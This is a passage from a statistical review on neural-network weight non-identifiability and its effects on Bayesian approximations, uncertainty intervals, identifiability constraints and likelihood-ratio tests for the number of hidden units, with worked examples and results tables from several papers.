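Reorderings cause a different problem, because a single normal distribution wide enough to cover two orderings has its centre between them, where the network may compute a function far from the true one. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa et al., 2024) shows in theory and in experiments that reorderings bias such approximations and worsen their predictions. The paper proposes spreading the approximation evenly over all orderings. This provably fits the posterior strictly better, and it also improved predictions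 in the paper's experiments.

Even exact distributions for the individual weights can omit what the data have determined. Kobialka and colleagues consider a linear network with one input and M hidden units, whose slope is the sum of each unit's input weight times its output weight. If the data fix the slope at β, each weight's variance is close to its prior variance, but the covariance between the two weights of a unit is β/M.

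With β = 2, M = 100 and a prior variance of 1, each weight's marginal posterior is almost the same as its prior, and the covariance between the two weights in a unit is only 0.02. Yet the 100 products always add up to exactly 2. If we drew the weights independently from their marginal posteriors, the slope would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 10.

Earlier studies found that mean-field approximations of very wide networks can end up not depending on the data at all. Kobialka and colleagues saw no sign of this in their sampled posteriors, where the weights remained correlated in complex ways.

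### Laplace approximations

The Laplace approximation uses a normal distribution that keeps the prior variance in every direction the data do not constrain. These directions are straight lines, but the sets of equivalent weights usually curve.

In the two-weight model, the unconstrained direction at (√2, √2) is (1, −1)/√2. With a prior variance of 1, a step of one standard deviation in this direction leads to (2.12, 0.71) and reduces the product of the weights from 2 to 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the standard error of the product is about 0.032, so a typical draw from the approximation gives a product about 16 standard errors away from 2.

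Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, identify this as the reason why networks drawn from a Laplace approximation often fit their own training data badly. It also explains why a further approximation, the linearised Laplace method, helps. This method replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the trained weights. In the example, the predicted slope then stays at exactly 2 after the step above, because the slope does not change to first order in that direction.

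They also tested a method that follows the curved sets more closely. It takes many small random steps in directions that change the function and recalculates those directions after each step. The table shows accuracy on new images for three standard data sets. The networks had 44,000 weights for the first two data sets and 270,000 for the third.

| Method | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects) |
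|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the Laplace approximation | 14.6% | 9.8% | 71.7% |
| Linearised Laplace | 92.6% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Many small steps | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. The ordinary Laplace draws did better on CIFAR-10 partly because Roy and colleagues had to use a much narrower prior to get meaningful results. In a separate test with a fixed number of weights, the underfitting decreased as more training data constrained more directions in weight space.

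The Laplace approximation also depends on which of several equivalent settings training happened to find. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, examine what happens when the user also chooses the prior variance from the data, by maximising the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood. For the one-unit network c·max(0, ax) with positive inputs and weights, they find that the chosen prior precision (one divided by the prior variance) is

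½·(−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)),

where κ is the sum of squared inputs divided by the noise variance and q = a² + c². Rescaling the unit changes q but not the function. If the true slope is 2 and κ is 1,000, the procedure gives the following results.

| Weights (a, c) | q | Chosen prior variance |
|---|---|---|
| (√2, √2) | 4 | 4.0 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 5.0 |
| (4, ½) | 16.25 | 16.3 |

In this example, the choice has a negligible effect on predictions because the data determine the slope, with a standard error of about 0.032 in every row. The choice matters more for predictions that the data do not determine, since their variance comes largely from the prior. In larger networks, Pal and Rai found that results varied substantially between rescaled copies of the same function.

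Their solution rescales every unit to a standard ratio of input to output weights before applying the Laplace method, so all rescaled copies of a network get the same marginal likelihood, prior variance and predictive uncertainty. The ratio is still a convention, although the user can choose it by maximising the marginal likelihood. The method guarantees only that rescaled copies agree, but in their experiments it also gave better uncertainty estimates than the standard Laplace method.

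An earlier paper, *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023), argues that the Laplace marginal likelihood *is* invariant, but it considers a different operation. It changes the coordinates of the whole weight space and transforms the prior and curvature to match. Pal and Rai keep the coordinates and the form of the prior, and move to different weights that give the same function.

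A doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), builds a posterior from the unconstrained directions alone, using a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction in the Fisher matrix's null space and variance 0 in all others. To first order, networks drawn from this distribution make the same predictions on the training inputs, so any disagreement on a new input reflects what the training data did not determine. Exact symmetries of the architecture add nothing to this disagreement. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration for large models and state-of-the-art detection of inputs unlike the training data.

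### When unidentified noise distorts predictions

So far, the true posterior has given good predictions even when approximations to it have not. In *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2022) note that the predictions of an ordinary Bayesian neural network concentrate on the true function under mild assumptions, although its weights are unidentified. They also describe a more harmful case.

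These networks have an extra input z, an unobserved random number that differs for every observation and is independent of x. Passing z through the network lets the noise in the outcomes take complicated forms. For example, z might represent a patient's unrecorded stress level in a model of treatment response. Fitting the model means estimating the weights together with a value of z for every observation.

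The simplest version has one unit with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive constant instead of setting them to zero. Its input is W(x + z). For any nonzero C, we can replace

W with W/C, and z with (C − 1)x + Cz,

without changing the fit to any observation, because the new noise plus x equals C(x + z).

The prior on z does not prevent this, and can even make it more likely. Suppose W = 3, the noise has variance 1 and the mean of x² is 3. With C = ¾, the weight becomes 4 and the noise becomes −¼x + ¾z. The mean square of the noise falls from 1 to 0.75, which gives it a higher density under a standard normal prior. This raises the log posterior density by 0.125 per observation, or 125 for 1,000 observations. The prior on W contributes only once to the total, and with a prior variance of 10, moving W from 3 to 4 lowers the log density by 0.35.

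With more data, the posterior therefore favors the wrong weight more strongly. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, for any bounded prior on the weights, the probability approaches 1 as n grows that some wrong combination of weights and noise has a higher posterior density than the true one. Their theorem for one unit requires the mean of x² to exceed the noise variance, and a second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer.

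On the training data, the fitted noise compensates for the wrong weight. For a new input, however, the model draws fresh noise that is independent of x. In the example, it then predicts with W = 4 instead of 3, so both the slope and the effect of the noise are a third too large.

These theorems concern the peak of the joint posterior over weights and noise, and the peak alone does not determine Bayesian predictions. If we averaged over all possible noise values for each W, W = 4 would fit the observed slope and scatter worse than W = 3. For most networks, however, this average requires too much computation. The usual variational method approximates the joint posterior instead, and it often produced poor fits in the accompanying experiments.

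Bad starting points were not the only cause. One experiment used a synthetic data set with two separate groups of outcomes and tested four ways of starting the optimisation, including one from the true weights and noise. In four of five random draws of the data, the solution with the best variational score came from starting at the joint posterior's peak, and it fitted the data poorly.

Their remedy enforces the model's assumptions about the noise during fitting. It starts with weights from an ordinary network and noise values centred on zero. It then penalises any dependence between the fitted noise and x, and any departure of that noise from its prior. On synthetic and real data, this gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than the standard methods.

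## Which uncertainty estimates remain valid without identified weights?

In the two-weight model y = abx + ε, the data determine the product ab but not a or b separately. The product is a function-level quantity, meaning it depends on the weights only through the function they produce. If the data determine that function, they also determine every function-level quantity, such as a prediction or an average effect, even when many weight settings produce the same function.

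An interval for a function-level quantity can still be wrong if the observed inputs do not cover the region that matters, the standard error leaves out a source of variation, or the estimate is biased.

### Prediction intervals for new outcomes

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns the output of any predictor into an interval for a new outcome. The common "split" version has four steps:

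1. Train a network on one part of the data.
2. For each of m held-out observations, compute the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort these errors and take the one at position 0.95(m + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input x, report f(x) plus or minus that error.

With m = 99, step 3 selects the 95th smallest error. Suppose the held-out observations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the interval contains the new outcome with probability at least 95 per cent.

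The argument for conformal prediction treats the trained network as a fixed function, so the guarantee holds whether or not the weights are identified, and even if training failed. However, a poor network gives wide intervals. Conformal prediction provides no information about the weights. It also does not show how close the network is to the true function, because the intervals include the noise in the outcomes.

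The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs. If 90 per cent of people belong to a group with 99 per cent coverage and the rest to a group with 59 per cent coverage, the overall coverage is 95 per cent. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for continuous inputs, no method can guarantee coverage at every input with intervals of finite expected length without further assumptions. The guarantee can fail if the new observations come from a different population.

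Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, estimate the outcome's distribution at each input. For each value q on a grid of outcome values, they train a ReLU network to estimate the probability that the outcome is at most q. After correcting any estimates that fall as q rises, they form a prediction interval from two grid values with an estimated probability of at least 95 per cent between them. The interval's coverage approaches the intended level if the networks' functions converge to the true probabilities, even if the weights do not converge.

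They also tested a simpler interval built from network estimates of a normal outcome's mean and variance. It covered too few outcomes even when the data were normal and the sample was large, because it left out estimation error. For example, if the noise has standard deviation 1 and the predicted mean has an independent error with standard deviation 0.5, an interval of ±1.96 around that mean covers only 92 per cent of outcomes.

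### Ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The disagreement between their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Reordering a network's hidden units does not affect this measure, because the ensemble compares outputs instead of weights. But the disagreement measures variation between training runs, which may have little to do with sampling error.

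In the two-weight model, every run that converges to the best fit gives the same slope. An ensemble would therefore show no uncertainty, although the slope has a standard error of 0.032 with 1,000 observations. In the XOR task, two families of networks fit all the data, but at the input (½, ½) one returns 0 and the other returns 1. The ensemble's spread at that input depends on how often training finds each family, which is not evidence of which family is correct.

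Training each network in an ensemble on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the data with replacement, adds sampling variation. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) reports that in a particle-physics task, bootstrap intervals had much better coverage than those from an ordinary ensemble with identical training. The paper's own method fits a weighted combination of networks and derives intervals from the fit. These intervals have correct coverage in large samples if the combined model is correctly specified. In tests, their coverage was correct when the ensemble was large enough.

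Another option is to average networks trained on random subsamples, as *Beyond Consistency* (2026) does to estimate relative risks in survival data. The variance of the average depends on the covariance between networks whose subsamples share one observation. The theory requires the architecture to grow with the sample, so that approximation error becomes negligible compared with sampling error. It also assumes that training reaches the accuracy the architecture allows.

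### Averages and treatment effects

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, use deep ReLU networks as a first step in estimating averages. Suppose we want to know the average outcome if everyone received a treatment. One network estimates μ(x), the expected outcome under treatment for people with characteristics x. Another estimates p(x), the probability that such people receive the treatment. The final estimate is the sample average of

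μ̂(x) + T·(y − μ̂(x))/p̂(x),

where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else.

The second term uses the treated people's outcomes to correct errors in μ̂. What remains is a bias equal to the average of

(μ̂(x) − μ(x))·(p̂(x) − p(x))/p̂(x).

The bias is a product of two errors, so it shrinks faster than 1/√n if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). It then becomes negligible compared with the standard error, which shrinks like 1/√n.

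For example, suppose μ̂ is too high by 0.05 everywhere, p̂ is 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the standard error is 0.02. Averaging μ̂ alone gives a bias of 0.05, or 2.5 standard errors, so a 95 per cent interval covers the truth only 29 per cent of the time. The correction reduces the bias to 0.0045 and raises coverage to 94 per cent.

The treatment effect is identified if every kind of person has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, and if no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome. The argument does not require identified weights. But the first-step networks must be accurate enough, and for fully connected networks the error bounds guarantee this only if the functions being estimated have more derivatives than there are continuous inputs. The theory also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which gradient descent may not do. *Deep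 Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020) extends the approach to economic models whose parameters vary between individuals.

### What do we lose by freezing the features?

Da Silva and colleagues compute standard errors only for the last layer's weights, conditional on the frozen features. Their theorem assumes that some setting of this layer gives the true distribution.

Even for function-level quantities, freezing the features can make standard errors too small. Suppose the network is v·tanh(wx) with true weights (v, w) = (2, 1), and half of the observations are at x = 0.5 and half at x = 2. With two weights and two input values, the fitted value at each input is the average outcome there. If we freeze w at its estimate and refit v, the fitted values stay the same. But the standard error based on v alone is only 43 per cent of the correct one at x = 0.5, so a nominal 95 per cent interval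 for the function there contains the true value only 60 per cent of the time. At x = 2 the coverage is 92 per cent.

In their largest example, da Silva and colleagues estimated people's ages from photographs. The network had 2,430,338 weights, but the standard errors accounted for only the 130 in its last layer. The age intervals contained 97.21 per cent of the ages in the training data but only about 89.35 per cent of those in the test data. About 505 of the 4,742 test ages fell outside their intervals, compared with the roughly 237 expected at 95 per cent coverage.

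The researchers attribute the shortfall partly to overfitting when they refit the last layer without early stopping. To limit this risk, they recommend a last hidden layer of about four units or fewer, but the age network had 64. They also fitted the features and the last layer to the same outcomes, so errors on the training data understate errors on new data. Refitting the last layer on separate data would avoid this reuse, but it would not correct for any gap between the true function and the best function that the frozen features can produce.

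### Random features and biased intervals

In *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026) study networks whose hidden weights are random and never trained. Only the output weights are fitted to the data, so the features do not depend on the outcomes. A sieve is a sequence of models that grows with the sample size.

Freezing the hidden weights removes their symmetries, but the output weights still become harder to determine as the network grows. If the hidden weights come from a bounded region, then as more units are added, some must have similar weights and so compute nearly the same feature. For a network with d inputs and K hidden units, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is provably at most a constant times K^(−2/(d+1)). The bound holds for any hidden weights in the region, including trained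 ones.

They fit the output weights by ridge regression, which adds a penalty r to each eigenvalue s_j² of the covariance matrix. Their theory covers quantities that are linear in the output weights, such as the function's value at a point. Instead of requiring every eigenvalue to stay large, it requires

Σ a_j² s_j²/(s_j² + r)

to stay away from zero. The numbers a_j, whose squares sum to 1, describe how much the quantity depends on each eigenvector after rescaling. The sum is close to 1 if the quantity depends mainly on directions that the data determine well, and close to 0 if it depends mainly on directions that the penalty determines. This is a graded version of the earlier condition for an estimable quantity, and it can hold even when the covariance matrix is singular. For a valid interval, the biases from approximation and from the penalty must also be small compared with the standard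 error.

The simulations used inputs between −1 and 1, noise with standard deviation 0.2, and three target functions. The function g₁ is a straight line with a narrow peak about 2 units high at x = 0, g₂ is a steep wave that fades quickly for positive x, and g₃ is a gentler wave. The number of hidden units increased from 15 for 100 observations to 40 for 3,000.

The first experiment used tanh units and 95 per cent intervals for the integral of the squared function. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 simulated data sets in which the interval contained the true value, with normally distributed hidden weights and sandwich standard errors.

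| Observations | g₁, penalty 10⁻⁶ | g₂, penalty 10⁻⁶ | g₃, penalty 10⁻⁶ | g₁, penalty 0.01 | g₂, penalty 0.01 | g₃, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 57.0 | 7.9 | 89.9 |
| 300 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 88.6 |
| 1,000 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 90.3 |
| 3,000 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 94.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 84.1 |

The larger penalty makes the output weights more stable, but coverage falls sharply for g₁ and g₂ because the estimates are biased. If an estimate is normal and its standard error is correct, a bias of one standard error lowers coverage from 95 to 83 per cent, a bias of two lowers it to 48 per cent, and a bias of three to 15 per cent. For g₁ with the larger penalty, the bias fell from 0.157 to 0.075 as the number of observations rose from 100 to 3,000. The average length of the interval fell much faster, from 0.348 to 0.053, so the intervals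 became worse with more data as the bias grew from about 1.8 standard errors to 5.5.

In a second experiment, Ballarin and colleagues compared activations, using the small penalty throughout. They constructed bootstrap intervals for the function's value at 31 points, again with 1,000 simulated data sets.

| Target | Tanh units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| g₁, line with a sharp peak | Better than ReLU at all points | Sometimes below 50 per cent within 0.25 of the peak |
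| g₂, steep wave | Much closer to 95 per cent than ReLU | Too low where the function is steep |
| g₃, gentle wave | Comparatively good | Comparatively good |

Approximation bias is a more likely explanation for the ReLU intervals' failure at the peak than nearly collinear features. Collinearity cannot be the whole explanation, because the ReLU intervals worked for g₃. In one of the three ReLU designs, the hidden weights had standard deviation 5 and the biases had standard deviation 2. On average, only about two of 15 creases, or six of 40, would fall within 0.1 of the peak's centre. A piecewise linear function with so few creases there cannot follow the peak closely.

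The bootstrap does not detect this problem because it generates new outcomes from a fitted curve that already misses the peak. The same hidden units can reproduce that curve, so the refitted curves vary around it. The paper does not prove that its bootstrap intervals are valid.

In a third experiment, with tanh units and 300 data sets per setting, the researchers compared the value g₁(0) with the average of g₁(X)(1 + X). The average had much less bias and was far less sensitive to the penalty. Its coverage stayed good with the smallest penalty even though the sum in their condition fell as the sample grew, so the condition, though sufficient for valid intervals, may not be necessary.

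### Can constraints make the weights identifiable?

Some constraints choose one weight setting from each group of equivalent settings. We can sort the units, require a positive input weight in each tanh unit, or fix the length of each ReLU unit's input weight vector at 1. The network can still compute the same functions, so these constraints do not make the fit worse. Fixing the lengths also removes the Fisher matrix's null directions due to rescaling, whereas sorting leaves the matrix unchanged.

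Sorting can cause problems when units are nearly tied. Suppose we sort two units by output weight, and both have a true output weight of 1 but respond to different inputs. Noise then determines which unit comes first, so the input weights labelled "unit 1" belong to one unit in about half of all samples and to the other in the rest. Their estimates therefore cluster around two different values, however large the sample is.

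None of these constraints identifies the weights of a redundant unit. If its output weight is zero, the direction of its input weights remains free. We could require every output weight to be at least 0.1 in absolute value, but this would cause bias if a unit's true effect is smaller, because the network could no longer represent it.

We can also break the symmetry between units by giving them different activation functions or different fixed connections. Random-weight networks are an extreme case, since they fix all the hidden weights. Their output weights are identified if the features are linearly independent, but the simulations show that the network may be unable to approximate the true function closely.

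In models that combine a linear term with a network, da Silva and colleagues require the two parts to use different inputs. Otherwise the network could reproduce the linear term, because βx + F(x) equals (β + 1)x + (F(x) − x). This rule prevents the network from representing interactions between its inputs and those in the linear term. It may also be insufficient when the network's inputs nearly determine an input to the linear term. For example, a network that sees a person's photograph could partly reproduce a linear effect of age.

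Their survival model for breast cancer patients needed another constraint. The model assumes that a share p of patients is cured and that the others' survival times follow a Weibull distribution. If the scale of that distribution is very large, uncured patients also survive for a very long time, so a cure is hard to distinguish from slow progression in the data. The researchers therefore required the scale to be below 40. The estimated cure rate depends partly on this limit, since 86 per cent of the survival times were censored (follow-up ended before a death).

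### Does identifiability limit what a model can learn?

Chatterjee and Sudijono argue that neural networks differ from other smooth parametric models in lacking identifiability. Their first theorem, described earlier, shows that the best-fitting network predicts better than the best constant whenever the mean of the outcome Y depends on the input X. The theorem requires at least one hidden layer, a linear output and an outcome with finite variance. X must also have a probability density if the activation is S-shaped, such as tanh. ReLU networks don't need that condition, but their last hidden layer must have at least two units.

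The proof shows that Y must be correlated with whether X lies on one side of some hyperplane. A network can approximate a step at that hyperplane by making its input weights very large. Its output weight and bias then set the step's two heights.

The second theorem applies to models f_θ with d parameters that can take any real values. The model must be twice continuously differentiable in its parameters and must compute a constant function at some setting θ₀. There are four further conditions:

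1. The Fisher matrix at θ₀ is invertible.
2. Any setting whose function is close to the constant is itself close to θ₀.
3. Near θ₀, a function of X with finite mean square bounds the second derivatives with respect to the parameters.
4. X can take more than d + 1 values.

Under these conditions, the model's best prediction of Y = g(X) is a constant for some non-constant function g. In the proof, g is the constant plus a small deviation that is uncorrelated with all d derivatives of the model at θ₀. Small parameter changes then do not improve the fit to first order, and the other conditions ensure that no other change improves it either.

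They mainly compare logistic regression, s(α + βx), with a network with one hidden unit, γ + δ·s(α + βx), where s is the logistic curve. Suppose X is standard normal, and Y equals 1 with probability 0.6 if |X| is above 0.674 and with probability 0.4 otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, so Y equals 1 half of the time. At α = β = 0, the derivatives of the logistic model with respect to α and β are ¼ and x/4. The deviation of Y's probability from 0.5 is symmetric around x = 0 and averages to zero, so its product with either derivative also averages to zero.

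The best logistic regression therefore predicts ½ everywhere, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The network can approximate a step at 0.674, predicting about 0.467 below it and 0.6 above it. This lowers the error to about 0.247. Using the true probabilities would give 0.24, so the step gives about a third of the possible improvement.

The theorems do not show that non-identifiability makes a model able to learn. The two-weight model abx is also unidentified, yet if X is standard normal and Y = X² − 1, its best slope is zero and it learns nothing. The one-unit network also has two more parameters than logistic regression, which let it compute more functions.

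The theorems also do not rule out a network that both fits well and has identified weights. The second theorem requires identifiability at a constant function, where the hidden unit is redundant. If β and δ are nonzero, the one-unit network's weights are identifiable, and fixing the sign of β leaves only one setting that produces the function.

Both theorems also assume a fixed number of parameters. Splines are smooth curves made from polynomial pieces. Their coefficients are identifiable, and they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval if we keep adding pieces. Ballarin and colleagues note that the covariance matrices of common spline bases stay well-conditioned as the number of pieces grows. A model that grows with the data can therefore be both flexible and identifiable.

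## Can a test tell how many hidden units a network needs?

A network with two hidden units always fits the data at least as well as a network with one, so to test whether the second unit is needed, we have to know how much improvement noise alone would produce. Wilks's chi-square theorem does not give the answer, because if the second unit is redundant, its weights have no unique true values.

### One unit, many directions

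The simplest version asks whether the data need any hidden unit at all. Take the model

y = v·tanh(wx + u) + ε

with noise variance 1 and the null hypothesis v = 0. Write h(x) for tanh(wx + u). If we fixed w and u in advance, estimating v would be an ordinary regression on h, and the likelihood-ratio statistic would be

(Σ yᵢh(xᵢ))² / Σ h(xᵢ)².

Under the null hypothesis, y is pure noise, so this statistic is the square of a standard normal variable Z, and its 5 per cent threshold is 3.84.

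But training also fits w and u. Each choice of their values gives its own Z, and the statistic is the largest Z² over all possible values. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after Robert Davies, who in 1977 and 1987 analysed tests in which some parameters exist only under the alternative hypothesis.

Two choices of w and u give nearly the same Z if their curves are nearly proportional on the observed inputs, and independent values of Z if the product of the two curves sums to zero over those inputs. The table shows the effect of the number of independent directions the search covers.

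| Independent directions | Probability that the largest Z² exceeds 3.84 | Correct 5 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.84 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 7.84 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 12.07 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 16.40 |

Counting the unit's three weights as three degrees of freedom raises the threshold to 7.81, but with 100 independent directions, noise alone would still push the test statistic above it about 40 per cent of the time.

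Fitting an ordinary regression with k extra terms also involves a search over infinitely many directions, because the terms can be combined in any proportions. But these directions all lie in a k-dimensional space, and the largest Z² among them has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. Tanh curves with different input weights and biases are linearly independent, apart from sign flips, so no finite-dimensional space contains them all. In the two-weight model y = abx + ε, by contrast, every value of b gives the same curve up to scale, so the chi-square limit still holds.

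### How the statistic can grow without limit

In Fukumizu's geometric description, the true function is a single point in the space of functions, although many weight settings produce it. For each setting of the free weights, the model contains a curve of functions that starts at this point. The starting directions of these curves, each scaled to have a Fisher information of 1, generate the tangent cone. In large samples, each direction's score is approximately standard normal, and the likelihood-ratio statistic is approximately the square of the largest positive score.

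Fukumizu proves that the statistic eventually exceeds any fixed value if the cone contains a sequence of these scaled directions that tends to zero in probability. A direction far along the sequence is close to zero for almost all observations, but its mean square is 1, so it must be very large for a few. Later directions concentrate on ever rarer observations, so they are almost uncorrelated with the earlier ones. We can therefore find as many nearly independent directions as we like.

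One redundant tanh unit is enough to produce such a sequence. With a large input weight, the unit is almost a step function, and the output bias can cancel its value on one side of the step. Shifting the step can then limit its effect to the lowest 1 per cent of inputs, the lowest 0.01 per cent, and so on. Fukumizu's theorem covers networks with one input and one hidden layer of tanh units, including those with normal noise or binary outcomes.

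The statistic can grow very slowly. Fukumizu cites a 1996 result by Hayasaka and colleagues that it grows like log log n when a single step unit is fitted to pure normal noise. A rough calculation explains this rate. A step that isolates 1 per cent of the inputs and a nested step that isolates 0.01 per cent have a correlation of 0.1. In a sample of n observations, a step can isolate any share from 1/n to 1, so the number of nearly independent steps grows like log n. The largest of m independent squared normals is about 2 log m for large m. Replacing m with log n gives 2 log log n, which is 3.9 for a thousand observations and 5.3 for a million.

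Two redundant units allow faster growth because the difference between two steps is a bump. Bumps over separate intervals are uncorrelated, so each interval adds an independent direction. Fukumizu divides part of the input range into m intervals and lets m grow like n^γ, with γ below 1/11 so that the normal approximation stays accurate for all the intervals at once. The largest squared score is then about 2γ log n.

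The resulting theorem states that, for some positive constant δ, the probability that the gain in log-likelihood exceeds δ log n does not fall to zero as n grows. This lower bound does not give the statistic's distribution, so it can't be used to set a threshold for a test.

### What changes if the weights are bounded?

In Fukumizu's proofs, the input weights can grow without limit. The function tanh(wx + u) changes between −0.96 and 0.96 over a distance of 4/|w| in x, so limiting |w| also limits how narrow a step or bump can be.

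Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for Regression Models Under Loss of Identifiability*, proves that with bounded weights the statistic has a finite limit. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function f and any sample. Let f₀ be the true function. Replacing f₀ with f reduces the sum of squared errors by

2Σ εᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)) − Σ (f(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ))².

Write f − f₀ as a size times a direction d with mean square 1. Whatever the size, the reduction is at most

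(Σ εᵢd(xᵢ))² / Σ d(xᵢ)².

This is the same expression as for a single fixed hidden unit, with d in place of h. Showing that the sums converge for all directions together is harder. Rynkiewicz does this by showing that the number of small sets needed to cover all the directions grows only as a power of the required precision.

For the best-fitting network, the reduction in squared error then converges in distribution to

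σ² · sup W(d)²,

where the supremum runs over all limiting directions and W is a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any finite set of directions are jointly normal. Each W(d) is standard normal, and the correlation between W(d₁) and W(d₂) is the average of d₁(x)d₂(x). The directions include changes to the weights of units that the true function needs, and new units with any permitted input weights. They also include the second-order effect of splitting one unit into two and moving their input weights apart. The theorem requires one hidden layer, an activation that is bounded along with its first two derivatives, and inputs with a finite fourth moment.

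This result is consistent with Fukumizu's. Any fixed bound gives a finite limit, but a larger bound raises that limit by allowing more directions. Without a bound, the number of usable directions keeps growing with the sample. The rough figures below assume that the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the network has two redundant tanh units, and that the narrowest bump has width 4/B, where B is the largest allowed input weight.

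| Largest input weight | Separate bumps | Approximate 5 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 400 | 100 | 12.1 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 16.4 |

With 1,000 observations and a bound of 4,000, each bump would contain about one observation, and the limit would be a poor approximation. A very large bound therefore satisfies the theorem but does not give a usable threshold. The limit also depends on the input distribution and the true function, so no general table of thresholds can exist. Because the theorem compares the fitted network with the true function, a test that compares two fitted networks must use the difference between two suprema of the same process.

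In *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, Rynkiewicz proves a related theorem that applies to choosing the number of units. The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded and that every output weight and every input weight vector stays at least a small distance from zero. Extra units then cannot be dead or constant, so they must duplicate units needed to represent the function. The likelihood-ratio statistic again has a finite limit, so a penalty that grows with n, such as BIC's, eventually exceeds any gain from fitting noise. If the penalty also grows more slowly than n, the penalised likelihood selects the true number of units with probability approaching 1. This argument fails with unbounded weights, because the statistic can then grow at least as fast as log n, the rate of BIC's penalty.

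These difficulties don't arise if we know the number of units and the function needs all of them. For this case, Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Testing the number of parameters of multidimensional MLP*, derives a chi-square limit for a test that certain weights are zero, such as the weight connecting one input to one hidden unit. With several outputs, getting this limit requires replacing the usual sum of squared errors with the log determinant of the error covariance matrix.

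### Choosing the hidden units at random

Economists often ask whether a linear model misses some nonlinear pattern, which amounts to asking whether a linear regression needs a hidden unit. In 1989 Halbert White proposed a test that avoids the search over directions by choosing the hidden units before looking at the outcomes. Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, used the following version:

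1. Fit a linear regression and keep its residuals.
2. Rescale the variables to lie between 0 and 1, and draw the input weights and biases of 10 or 20 logistic units uniformly between −2 and 2.
3. Calculate the units' activations. These are strongly correlated with the inputs and with each other, so replace them with their principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations ordered by variance. Drop the first component and keep the next two or three.
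4. Regress the residuals on the inputs and the chosen components. Multiply the R² of this regression by n, and compare the result with a chi-square distribution with two or three degrees of freedom.

The chi-square distribution is correct in large samples because the test checks only two or three directions, chosen without using the outcomes. The test assumes that the noise variance does not depend on the inputs, although a modified statistic can relax this assumption.

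In simulations, the test's thresholds were close to their theoretical values. For a linear series of 200 observations, the 5 per cent threshold with 20 hidden units was 5.65, compared with 5.99 in theory. The next table shows how often the neural network test, with ten hidden units, and three other tests detected nonlinearity in series of 200 observations, at the 5 per cent level and with 1,000 simulations each. Tsay's test adds products of past values to the regression, RESET adds powers of the fitted value, and White's information matrix test checks the model's scores for correlation over time.

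| Type of relationship | Neural network | Tsay | RESET | Information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past value multiplied by past noise | 58.0% | 39.3% | 40.2% | 99.5% |
| Slope changes when the past value is far from zero | 79.8% | 4.2% | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Only the sign of the past value matters | 98.9% | 15.0% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| Smooth nonlinear function of the past value | 20.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 5.5% |
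| Square of another variable | 100% | 100% | 95.4% | 79.5% |

The neural network test was by far the best at detecting abrupt changes, but no test was best for every series.

However, the result on real data can depend heavily on the draw. For monthly changes in the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, five draws gave p-values of 0.001, 0.001, 0.003, 0.053 and 0.243. Lee and his co-authors recommend making several draws and applying a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of draws. The corrected value here was 0.003.

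Lee, Xi and Zhang (2013), in *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that simulations hide this problem because they average over draws of hidden units as well as over data sets. They simulated one data set of 200 observations with a truly linear relationship and tested it 100 times, drawing new hidden units each time. The p-values ranged from 0.08 to 0.67 with 20 units per test, but only from 0.28 to 0.46 with 1,000.

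The number of hidden units also affected results on real data. For the US money stock between 1990 and 2011, the test rejected linearity at the 10 per cent level in 8 of 20 draws with 20 units, and in all 20 draws with 1,000 units. Results for the interest rate series were less stable. Even with 1,000 units, the test did not reject linearity in three of the 20 draws.

Using more units makes the test more repeatable, but not much more powerful. With fresh draws in each simulation, raising the number of units from 20 to 1,000 increased the detection rate for the sign-based series only from 81.2 to 83.5 per cent. The test still uses three principal components, so it can miss a pattern that lies mostly outside them.

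### Searching over the hidden unit's weights

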